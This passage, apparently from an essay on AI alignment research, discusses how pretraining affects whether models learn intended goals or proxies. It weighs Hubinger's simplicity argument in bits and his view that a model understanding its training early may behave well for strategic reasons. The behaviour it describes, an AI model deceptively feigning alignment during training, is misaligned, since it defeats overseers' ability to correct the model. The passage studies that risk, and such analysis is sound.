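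But pretraining also makes proxies easier to detect. A model that has a feature for "what the user wants" very likely has one for "what the user will approve of" too, and the two may nearly always agree in training. The pretrained networks that classified birds had learned to recognize the birds but still often relied on the background. To learn the intended goal, a model needs the right concept, and training has to reward it for acting on that concept when the proxy gives a different answer.

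The reply also affects the comparison of lengths. If the world model already contains a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to point to any one of them. So if the intended goal and its rival are each a single concept, their lengths should differ by at most about 20 bits, however complicated the concepts are. Hubinger says he doesn't know whether the aligned model's disadvantage is nearer to 10 bits or 10,000, and this calculation suggests the lower end. But it assumes that the intended goal is a single concept, and his list of near misses gives some reason to doubt that. Even a 10-bit disadvantage would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000 if probability falls as 2^(−K).

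Pretraining also determines the order in which a model learns things, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. A model that understands what people want before it has any long-term goals might adopt the intended goal. In Hubinger's second version, this early understanding is dangerous, because a model that understands its training while its goals are still rough can improve fastest by behaving well for strategic reasons. He still guesses that language models trained only to predict text will not be deceptive, because prediction is such a simple objective, but he is less confident about models that are then trained for human approval. The closest experimental evidence comes from Brown and Young's mazes, where early goals partly persisted, but those agents had no concepts from pretraining and did not understand that they were being trained.
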